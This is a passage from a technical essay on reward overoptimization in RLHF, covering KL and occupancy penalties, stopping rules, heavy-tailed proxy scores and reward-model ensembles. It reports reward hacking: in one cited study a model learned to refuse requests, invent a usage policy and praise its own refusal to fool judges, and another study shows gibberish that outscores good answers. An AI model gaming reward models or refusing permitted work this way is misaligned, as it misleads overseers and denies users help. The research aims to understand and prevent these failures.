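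This doesn't undermine the 2022 result, which compared coefficients within one algorithm. But the frontier evidently depends on the training method. Best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning had different frontiers even in the 2022 work, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a method that kept gold reward from declining at distances where a KL penalty failed to.

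A second experiment by Ackermann and colleagues bears more directly on whether a penalty merely stops training early. On a set of general instructions, they applied early stopping to every run, and the KL penalty still raised the win rate from 21.7% to 27.6% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 44.2% to 52.8% for one with 3 billion. A penalty that only stopped training sooner should add little to a run that already stops at a good point. But the researchers tuned the penalty strength for each model, and the unpenalized runs had no such setting, so part of the gain may come from picking the best of several attempts. They also did not compare the policies at equal KL divergence.

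Sometimes a penalty seems to work by stabilizing training. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a KL penalty and that a coefficient as small as 0.0001 solved the problem. For a pass/fail score, the optimal policy under that coefficient raises the log-odds of passing by 10,000, so the penalty puts no practical limit on where the policy ends up. It presumably prevented the collapse by damping the updates during training. If so, the penalty fixed an optimizer failure, and an engineer who took the recovery as proof that the model was exploiting its proxy would be mistaken.

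### Distance is not direction

Two examples illustrate Gao and colleagues' warning that KL divergence is a poor measure of optimization. Suppose the reference opens its answers with any of 1,000 equally likely and equally good greetings, and the trained policy always uses the same one. The policy has moved 6.9 nats, but its answers are as good as before. In the case of the one-in-a-thousand fault, raising the share of worthless outputs from 0.1% to 10% moves the policy only 0.37 nats.

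At very small distances, though, there is a limit to the harm. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality gives

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R]\,\bigr| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})/2}.$$

At 0.02 nats, average true reward cannot have changed by more than 0.1. The proxy does not appear in the inequality at all, so a tight enough penalty limits the damage from any cause. The protection soon runs out. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1 and rules out nothing, and best-of-*n* with 1,000 samples is already at about 6. (The bound also concerns the true reward only. A proxy with heavy-tailed errors can give a policy an enormous score at almost no distance.)

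The inequality is useful for checking claims that a tiny move from the reference model did great harm. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions went from 50% correct at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the logged KL divergence rose from about 0.001 to 0.007. If those logs measured the divergence of whole answers, accuracy could have differed from the reference's by at most 2 percentage points at step 15 and 6 points at step 45, so a fall of 17 points between the two would be impossible. Sampling error may explain some of the fall, which amounts to only 14 of the test's 84 questions. More likely, the logs give an average per token, as training software often does. For an answer of 200 tokens, 0.007 per token comes to about 1.5 nats, which is enough to allow a fall of that size. The harm was real, since accuracy on a larger test was down 43 points by the end of training,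 but the model had probably moved further from the reference than the logged figures suggest.

### Penalties on actions and on where they lead

The choice of distance matters even more for a system that acts repeatedly. A standard KL penalty compares action distributions, the probabilities of each action in a given situation, but not how often the two policies get into that situation. Suppose the reference makes an irreversible mistake with probability 0.1% at each step, and the trained policy makes it with probability 1%. The KL divergence is only 0.014 nats per step, but after 100 steps the reference has made the mistake in about 10% of cases and the trained policy in about 63%.

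Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore recommend penalizing differences in the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting less. One of their tests simulates patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is the patient's health, but the proxy puts more weight on reducing the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

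They tried both penalties with a range of coefficients and reported the best result for each. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in units that differ from row to row.

| Simulation | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | KL penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −0.93 |
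| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 8.54 |

In the glucose simulation, the usual penalty, on actions, raised true reward from −599.0 to −73.4. The reference policy scored −72.6, so the penalty had only undone the training. The penalty on occupancy took the policy well beyond the reference, most of the way to what training on the true reward achieved. An engineer who tried only the action penalty and found that it never beat the reference would be wrong to conclude that the proxy was worthless or that exploitation was not the problem, because that penalty measured the wrong distance.

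The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, because its answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the penalties to differ once language models were trained on long conversations and tool use.

They also recommend replacing KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}] - 1$, which punishes rare outputs much more severely. Moving from 20% legible pictures to 100% has a KL divergence of 1.61 and a $\chi^2$ of 4. The policy that produced the one-in-a-thousand fault about 96% of the time has a KL divergence of 6.4, four times as large, but its $\chi^2$ is about 914. In their theorem the proxy has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior, and each gain is in standard deviations under the reference. Then

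$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\Bigl(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Bigr).$$

With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 2 and a $\chi^2$ of 4, the true gain must be at least 1. With a $\chi^2$ of 914, the theorem does not guarantee any gain. Like Pinsker's inequality, the theorem does not depend on how the proxy came to be wrong. It requires only the correlation, so a good result under this penalty would not identify the error either.

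In the experiment with a language model, the chi-squared penalty did little better than the KL penalty. The best chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the best KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The reference policy scored 16.37 and unpenalized training 9.16. Laidlaw and colleagues give no score for training on the true reward, because they found that enough optimization could hack their gold model too.

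### A stopping rule that never consults the true reward

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that needs no separate measure of quality. The paper uses small decision problems, such as finding a path across a grid, for which a computer can calculate the best policy.

They argue geometrically, representing each policy as a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure. A reward function then corresponds to a direction, and average reward rises as the point moves that way. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it hits a face. The point can then only slide along the surface, so its path turns further and further from the proxy's direction. True reward falls once the path makes an angle of more than 90° with the true reward's direction.

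Suppose the engineer knows that the true direction lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy's. If the path is now at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy, the true direction could be as much as $\varphi + \theta$ away from the path. The rule is to stop training when $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90°. The engineer can detect this from the proxy's gain per unit of distance, which then drops below $\sin\theta$ times its largest possible value. For $\theta = 30°$, the threshold is half the largest possible value.

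Karwowski and colleagues randomly generated many problems and pairs of true and proxy rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the stopping rule, and in none with it. But the rule also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of problem. This is because it stops optimization as soon as *any* true reward within the angle would start to fall, even though most of them would still be rising.

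The rule's perfect record does not favor one account of the failure over another, because the theorem guarantees that record for every true reward within the angle $\theta$. The guarantee holds only if $\theta$ is large enough to include the true reward. Otherwise, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule.

### Stopping helps whatever the harm is

An example in Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, shows how little a stopping rule needs to know. Training increases a single number $x$. The score it optimizes, which they call the surrogate, is $1 - e^{-x}$, and the true reward is

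$$J(x) = 1 - e^{-x} - 0.15x.$$

The surrogate always rises, but by less and less. The last term of $J$ is the harm, which the example stipulates. True reward peaks at 0.565 when $x$ is about 1.9, then falls to 0.449 by the end of training at step 60.

In repeated simulations with noisy measurements, stopping when the true reward appeared to level off gave an average of 0.560, and stopping when the surrogate appeared to level off gave 0.547. Stopping on the surrogate therefore gave almost nine-tenths of the benefit, even though the surrogate does not reflect the harm at all. The surrogate's gains eventually become too small to detect in the noise, so training ends before the harm has grown very large.

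Chen and colleagues trained a language model on one decision within a longer task and worried that this could change its behavior elsewhere in the task. But the arithmetic is the same whatever causes the harm, as in the toy model with three worlds.

One of their real training runs showed the kind of harm that concerned them. They trained a model on requests that initially lack a necessary tool. Accuracy on that task kept rising, but between steps 30 and 45 accuracy fell from 72% to 68% on ordinary requests and from 61% to 53% on long-context requests. Stopping at step 30 would have avoided both losses. The score appears to have been accurate for the task it covered, but it did not cover the tasks where the damage occurred.

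Early stopping can also harm runs that are going well, which is easy to overlook when examining only runs that went wrong. *EvalStop* (2026) compared stopping rules for a platform that runs many training jobs at once. Rules that stopped every job at a fixed point scored best on speed and compute use, but they cut short 64.5% of healthy jobs. Waiting for the training loss to level off did not distinguish overoptimization from normal convergence. A rule based on separate evaluations stopped only 1.5% of healthy jobs.

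In best-of-*n* sampling, a decline may reverse as more samples are drawn. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes problems where the proxy gives wrong answers a higher average score but gives right answers a wider spread of scores. The top-scoring answer tends to be wrong when there are only a few samples, but with very many it tends to come from the wider distribution and so to be right. Stopping during the decline would miss this recovery. The paper finds that such cases are rare.

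### Stopping the policy and stopping the proxy

Early stopping has an older use, which is to keep a predictor from *overfitting*. Suppose a classifier learns from 1,000 photographs, 50 of which have the wrong label. It tends to learn the general pattern first and memorize the wrong labels later. As it memorizes them, its accuracy keeps rising on the training photographs but falls on new ones, so stopping between the two stages gives the best classifier.

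Gao and colleagues observe that one can treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy and performance on new data as the goal. Overfitting and proxy exploitation also produce similar curves. A policy could overfit even if the proxy scored every answer correctly, by memorizing good answers to its training prompts and getting worse on others. Early stopping would help, and the engineer might wrongly blame the proxy. Checking the true reward on the training prompts would distinguish the two, because with pure overfitting it would still be rising there.

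Engineers can also stop training the proxy early, before it memorizes the comparisons it is trained on. This changes the proxy's scores but lets the policy move as far as before. If true reward then improves at the same KL divergence, the proxy's errors must have contributed to the problem, which stopping the policy early cannot show.

In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues tested whether proxies with little data were failing because they had too few training steps. Going through the same data four times instead of once did not change the gold score at all, while going once through four times as much data improved it substantially. Those proxies needed more comparisons, and training them for longer or shorter was no substitute.

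Equal KL divergence matters because a reward model trained for less time often gives less extreme scores. The optimal policy depends on the score only through $r/\beta$, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling the KL coefficient $\beta$. Unless the engineer rescales the scores or compares policies at equal KL divergence, stopping the reward model's training early may just be another way of limiting how far the policy moves from the reference policy.

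## Can exploitable errors remain while the KL penalty does its job?

A KL penalty can be a misleading test for exploitation in two ways. It can fail even when the policy is exploiting its proxy, which may lead the engineer to look for another cause. It can also succeed without correcting any of the proxy's errors, because it restrains the policy and doesn't change how the proxy scores outputs. Whether the penalty succeeds depends largely on how often the proxy makes very large errors.

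### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. A score $X$ is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that

$$e^{at}\,P(X>t)\to\infty \quad \text{for every } a>0,$$

and *light-tailed* otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed. It exceeds its mean by 10 standard deviations about once in $10^{23}$ draws. If instead $P(X>t)=1/t^2$, a score exceeds 10 once in 100 draws and exceeds 10,000 once in $10^8$.

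If a proxy's scores follow this second pattern under the reference policy, outputs that score above 10,000 average 20,000. Suppose training raises their share from one in $10^8$ to one in 1,000. The average score then rises by about 20, while the KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.01 nats ($0.001 \times \ln(0.001/10^{-8})$, minus about 0.001 because other outputs become less likely). If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, no policy at that KL divergence could raise the average by more than about 0.14.

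Rarer outputs require even less KL divergence for the same gain. Raising the share of outputs that score above one million from one in $10^{12}$ to one in 100,000 also adds about 20 to the average score, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats.

### What the penalty can and cannot guarantee

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, then for any average score, however high, and any KL divergence, however small, some policy achieves both. They construct this policy as in the example, by raising the share of outputs above a threshold and leaving all other proportions unchanged. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference policy's average as the divergence shrinks to zero. The policy can then have a very high proxy score with almost no gain in true reward, which they call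 catastrophic Goodhart.

True reward does not collapse at such small distances. If the favored outputs in the first example are worthless and true reward lies between 0 and 1, average true reward falls by at most 0.001. An engineer who had seen a large decline without the penalty would conclude that the penalty had fixed the problem, even though the proxy's entire gain would come from overrated outputs that the policy produces once in a thousand tries.

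Kwa and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for a proxy that equals the true reward $V$ plus an error $X$. If $V$ and $X$ are light-tailed and independent, and $V$ is unbounded, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The formula for that policy contains the factor $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$, which splits into $e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$. Because $X$ is independent of $V$, the second part does not change the distribution of $V$, so the policy gets the same true reward as if the engineer had trained it on $V$ itself with the same coefficient. The error only adds some KL divergence. With a heavy-tailed error, the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so the formula no longer defines a policy.

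### When the error depends on quality

Under these assumptions there would be no decline for a penalty to cure, yet Gao and colleagues observed one in 2022. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption is what fails, and they show how little it takes. Let true quality be normal with a standard deviation of 1, and let the proxy be exact except on middling outputs (quality between −1 and 1), where it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. But only middling outputs can reach very high scores by luck, so those are what an optimizer finds. Expected quality stays bounded however high the score. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is actually 1, because the best of the middling outputs need the least luck, but their point survives.)

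Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when quality and error are jointly normal but correlated. If the proxy score is $s$ points above average, expected true quality is above average by

$$s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}.$$

The fraction is positive whenever quality varies more than the error does, so further optimization still helps. Otherwise, it can be negative. For example, if quality has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, an output that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is on average 1 point below average in quality. But optimizing that proxy would lower quality from the first training step. Because the formula is linear, it cannot produce a rise in quality followed by a fall.

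They also study a case in which the error is heavy-tailed and its largest values tend to fall on the worst outputs. Expected quality then falls toward its minimum as the proxy rises. Independent error cannot push quality below the reference's level, so if training itself was sound, a drop below that level suggests that the proxy's errors favor bad outputs. Exploitation and coverage error can both cause such a drop.

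### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on the language model Pythia. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores looked normally distributed, and so did Starling's scores on the chatbot's text. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because of an outlier.

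Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token strings with high Starling scores. The best string scored 2.24, but its log-probability under the chatbot was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be

$$0.01\,\bigl(\ln 0.01 + 1339.70\bigr) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

from the chatbot and would gain only about 0.026 in average score. (That gain requires an average score of −0.33 for the chatbot. The paper's printed subtraction, with +0.33, would give 0.019.) Best-of-*n* sampling with about 1.7 million samples moves equally far, and with normal scores a policy at that distance could gain up to 5.2 standard deviations. This string is a terrible bargain for the optimizer.

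These measurements are of the proxy's scores, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the proxy's errors are light-tailed too. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings. The first theorem shows that certain policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy score and KL divergence would both grow large in practice, which might allow true reward to grow as well.

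### A failed penalty with a known cause

To see whether training could find such a policy, Kwa and colleagues built a proxy with a known fault. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often "the" appeared. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model, automatically adjusting the penalty to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the answers were reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later they were mostly "the", and the proxy score passed one billion.

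The cause of the failure is certain because the researchers introduced it themselves. The KL penalty did not prevent the failure, but they do not report the final KL divergence, so the run may have exceeded its target. Limiting the size of the scores would have prevented the failure.

In the earlier table of invented probabilities, a KL penalty had a 90% chance of helping if the policy was exploiting its proxy. That figure could be far too high for a heavy-tailed proxy, in which case the penalty's failure to help would be only weak evidence against exploitation.

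The scale of the scores alone may determine whether a penalty works. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, raised a proxy's scores to powers of up to 10, keeping their signs. With the eighth power, a score of 1.5 becomes about 26 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. The ranking of outputs does not change, so the proxy's ranking errors stay the same. But when the stretched scores were used with a KL penalty, the score from a separate reward model rose and then collapsed, while the proxy score generally kept rising.

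They also tried penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that grow sharply when rare outputs become much more likely. The order-2 version is $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence. Raising the total probability of some outputs from one in $10^8$ to one in 1,000 gives a KL divergence of 0.01 nats but an order-2 Rényi divergence of 4.6. With these penalties, the separate score generally rose and leveled off. This fits the theory, but the comparison used the same coefficient for every penalty. Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL divergence, so some of the benefit may come from a larger penalty overall.

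Exploits can also consist of fluent text. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on scores from language models acting as judges. One model learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add a note declaring the refusal appropriate. This fooled both the larger "gold" judge and GPT-4.1, the usual judge on a public benchmark, where the model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against a baseline. Liu and colleagues left out the KL penalty by default because they had not seen it improve performance. Since the exploit fooled the gold judge, a recovery in the gold score would have been poor evidence that the exploit was gone.

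A penalty that reduces exploitation in some settings can even reduce accuracy in others. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had made the model exploit an imperfect answer checker less often than the base model did. A strong KL penalty pulled the model back toward the base model's mix of right and wrong answers among those the checker accepted, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. An engineer might take such a drop as a sign that the checker was sound.

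### Gibberish that outscores good answers

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the errors in a well-regarded proxy can be. The researchers targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. A second language model wrote ordinary text, the researchers replaced each token with another by a fixed rule, and the reward model scored the resulting gibberish. They trained the second model, without a KL penalty, to raise that score.

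| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Scrambled text before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Scrambled text after training | 43.78 | 100% |

One prompt was to write a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The reward model scored GPT-5's story 30.63 and a jumble of programming terms and foreign words 43.75. Attacks on a second reward model from the same series succeeded more than 90% of the time.

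Random tokens are as worthless and as unlike normal answers as the high-scoring gibberish, but the reward model scores them low, so unfamiliar input alone does not explain the high scores. Training on the proxy found the particular gibberish that the reward model overrates, which is exploitation in the sense used here. A related attack reinterpreted the writer's tokens in another model's vocabulary. The first 1,792 tokens of a response scored about 7 on average and the full 2,048 scored more than 30, so a check of shorter passages would have missed the fault.

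These results are consistent with the finding of light tails. How heavy the tail is depends on how likely the reference policy is to produce high-scoring text, and a policy that writes normal prose almost never produces this gibberish. A proxy can therefore have light-tailed scores and still make enormous errors on text the policy rarely writes.

He and colleagues derive from the formula for the optimal policy that its log-odds of producing one output rather than another equal the reference's log-odds plus $1/\beta$ times the gap between the two outputs' proxy scores.

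Suppose a reference policy normally writes answers that score 17.48, and its log-probability for a particular 2,048-token piece of gibberish is −20,480, or 10 nats per token. The gibberish scores 26.3 points higher. With $\beta=0.1$ this raises its log-odds by 263, which makes no practical difference. With $\beta=0.001$ it raises them by 26,300, and the optimal policy prefers gibberish. The reward model is identical in the two cases. (Repetitive gibberish would probably cost less than 10 nats per token, because language models predict repetition well.)

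Zhang, Li and colleagues ran a similar attack with a KL penalty, and the policy still learned to exploit the reward model. But their penalty measured how far the policy had moved from the reference in its own tokens, before the change of vocabulary turned them into gibberish. The same change turns the reference's output into gibberish too, so the penalty could not make gibberish improbable. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how well a penalty protects a policy whose answers reach the reward model unscrambled.

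### Does an unreachable error matter?

The penalty masks these errors, in the sense that good results with it do not show that the proxy is sound. The errors can still be exploited if an engineer weakens the penalty or trains a different policy on the same proxy.

But "mask" can also suggest that the hidden errors caused the original failure, and they may not have. A policy 10 nats from the reference can produce Kwa and colleagues' best string at most about 0.75% of the time. If true reward has already fallen sharply at that distance, some other error or a fault in training must be responsible. Finding gibberish that a reward model scores highly does not show that an earlier policy was exploiting the reward model.

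One could also reply that an error doesn't matter if no deployed policy reaches it. Every learned predictor is wrong about something, and a reward model only needs to be right about the outputs it scores. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) partly agree. They accept that a KL penalty keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are already very unlikely under the reference policy.

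Cohen and colleagues doubt that a KL penalty toward an imitative model always prevents exploitation. A model trained to imitate careful people has limited evidence about what they would do in a new situation, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized imitator that considers every computable pattern of behavior and favors those with short programs. One such pattern is to act normally until some simple, unprecedented event occurs, and then to pursue nearly the highest possible reward. If describing that change takes 100 extra bits of program, the policy's total KL divergence from the imitator is at most about 69 nats, however long it acts. They also fine-tuned a language model with a KL penalty for departing from an existing predictive model, and the fine-tuned model exploited the probability that the predictive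 model still gave to simple behavior. The result was bad but not catastrophic, and they considered systems of the time too weak to show the full failure.

The reply is most convincing for gibberish and a fixed training setup with a strong penalty. It is weaker for the false refusals that Liu and colleagues found, because these are ordinary sentences that a language model can easily write. Even where the reply succeeds, it undermines the inference from the penalty's success to the claim that the policy was exploiting those errors. If the policy never reaches the errors with or without the penalty, its recovery would have been the same had they not existed.

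## Do uncertainty penalties respond to exploitation in particular?

An uncertainty penalty, unlike a KL penalty, is meant to act only where the proxy is unreliable. Its success may therefore be better evidence that the policy was exploiting the proxy, but only if reward models disagree about the outputs that the policy exploits and agree about the rest.

### Two rules for using an ensemble

*RewardUQ* calls ensembles the predominant way to measure a reward model's uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two conservative ways to combine the members' scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

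$$r_{\min}(x) = \min_i r_i(x), \qquad r_\lambda(x) = \bar r(x) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \bigl(r_i(x)-\bar r(x)\bigr)^2.$$

Other researchers subtract the standard deviation instead of the variance. Suppose five reward models score two answers to the same prompt.

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Variance | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.02 | 1.99 |
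| B | 5, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.84 | 1.48 |

Answer B has the higher average only because one model gives it a 5. Answer A ranks higher under both conservative rules, which is what the engineer wants if the 5 is a mistake. The lowest score can overrate an answer only if every model in the ensemble does.

The variance rule penalizes disagreement in either direction. An answer with scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2 has an average of 2 and a variance of 4, so its penalized score is 0, although four of the five models score it higher than A. An answer that gets a 4 from every model keeps the full 4, even if all five scores are wrong.

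*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives both rules from a single formula that also contains the KL coefficient $\beta$:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\beta}\bigr].$$

The expectation is over the possible values of the uncertain score. The result approaches the average score when $\beta$ is very large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is close to zero. If the uncertainty is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the result equals $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. In the example, B ranks above A with $\beta = 10$ (2.31 to 2.00), but A ranks above B with $\beta = 1$ (1.99 to 1.86).

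An engineer who follows this formula cannot test the two penalties separately, because strengthening the KL penalty weakens the uncertainty penalty. But most engineers set the two weights independently. Coste and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ such as 0.1 and 0.5, whereas the formula would give 50 for a KL coefficient of 0.01.

### How much does the penalty add to averaging?

Coste and colleagues used the same gold-model design as Gao and colleagues. In one version of the data they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the policy 1.4 billion. The five proxies in each ensemble shared pretraining and data, and differed only in the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data.

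With best-of-*n* sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score over single proxies by up to about 70% when the labels were noisy, and by about 30% when they were clean. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually declined under simple averaging of the five scores, but not under either conservative rule.

Best-of-*n* is a particularly good test here, because picking the top scorer of *n* samples moves the policy about equally far from the reference whichever scoring rule is used. At 12,500 samples, the largest *n* tested, the KL divergence is about 8.4 nats. The conservative rules therefore did not avoid the decline by keeping the policy closer to the reference.

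Most of the improvement over single proxies, though, came from averaging. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the gold model preferred the ensemble's answer to a single proxy's, so 50% means no improvement. All the proxies in the table learned from noisy labels.

| Method | Proxy size | Average only | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
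| Best-of-*n* | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-*n* | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

For the 44-million-parameter proxies, the penalty added 0.4 points to a gain of 7.8. Averaging helps because it makes the proxy more accurate. In the earlier example of the selection effect, averaging five proxies with independent errors would cut the noise variance to a fifth. We would then expect an output that scores 3 points above average to be 2.5 points better than average, instead of 1.5. Proxies that share their data have partly shared errors, so the real benefit is smaller. An ensemble can therefore beat a single proxy even if no policy was exploiting its proxy and the penalty had no effect.

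The penalty had a larger effect with PPO, adding 8.2 points for the smallest proxies and 6.9 for the largest. Without a KL penalty, both conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A KL penalty alone needed a coefficient of 0.2, twenty times as large, to prevent overoptimization, and this significantly lowered the gold score. An uncertainty penalty that merely held the policy back would have lowered the score similarly, so this result is evidence that the ensemble also did something else.

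It is harder to say how much of the PPO result comes from the deduction for disagreement. Coste and colleagues compared final scores after a fixed number of training steps, when the policies could be at different distances from the reference. In their main comparison, they also used the KL coefficient that worked best for each method, which with noisy labels was 0.1 for plain averaging and 0.01 for the others. So the penalty helped most where the distance could vary. It may have helped by limiting how far the policy moved, or PPO may find many more outputs on which the reward models disagree than sampling does, which would give the penalty more to correct.

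Coste and colleagues also found that, with noisy labels, the variance among the five proxies grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy optimized their average, but only by about 20% with the penalty. They take this as a hint that the unpenalized policy exploits whichever proxy overrates an answer. But the penalty directly discourages variance, so variance should stay low whatever caused the original decline. Variance also measures only the size of the disagreement, so it cannot show whether the dissenting scores were too high or too low.

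Their sample answers show an error that the penalty left in place. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single proxy kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policy with the variance penalty avoided the repetition but placed Seattle-Tacoma airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive south. Small reward models probably cannot check such a fact, so there is no reason to expect their scores to differ over it.

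### Twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) studied how much reward models differ when only their random seeds differ. They pretrained a language model from scratch five times, then fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models. They repeated this at three model sizes and on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are factually consistent with a news article.

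On familiar data the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones agreed with human raters about Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged on the outputs that optimization selected. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave the winners an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models that shared its pretraining gave the same winners an average of 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35.

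About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the model that did the choosing. The selection effect makes some such gap inevitable, but the comparison is more informative about ensembles. Models with the same pretraining exposed less than half as much of the gap as models with different pretraining did, and the members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles all had the same pretraining.

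Ensembles with varied pretraining did perform better. At the same 64 samples, with the ensembles' scores simply averaged, the summaries they chose beat the reference policy's 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single models. Subtracting the standard deviation lowered the best figure slightly, to 89.5%. On the assistant task, with 32 samples, it lowered the win rate from 81.6% to 79.7%. When the reward models were small, it helped on summaries by at most one point. In all these comparisons, the KL divergence was nearly constant and the deduction for disagreement helped little or not at all.

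The researchers also trained policies by reinforcement learning. The table shows the policies' average scores from a larger reward model used as a judge. Each row uses the weakest KL coefficient with a reported result at that size.

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Shared pretraining, average | Shared pretraining, average − std. dev. | Varied pretraining, average | Varied pretraining, average − std. dev. |
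|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, 220 million | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.64 |
| Summaries, 220 million | −1.78 | −1.31 | −1.19 | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 1.43 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 2.04 | 2.02 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.17 | 2.37 | 2.40 |

Varying the pretraining usually made much more difference than subtracting the standard deviation, which helped in some rows and hurt in others. The policies in a row share a KL coefficient but not necessarily a KL divergence, so the small differences mean little. The researchers did plot reward against KL divergence for ensembles that used the median score, and those with varied pretraining had a better reward frontier than single models. The median does not penalize uncertainty, so the improvement must come from combining the scores.

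### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found that disagreement among the reward models grew during reinforcement learning, especially with a weak KL penalty. A penalty on disagreement depends on this growth. But they also found that some of the trained model's habits grew without producing enough disagreement for such a penalty to stop them.

A simple formula shows how this can happen. Let each model's score be

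$$r_i(x) = R(x) + C(x) + e_i(x),$$

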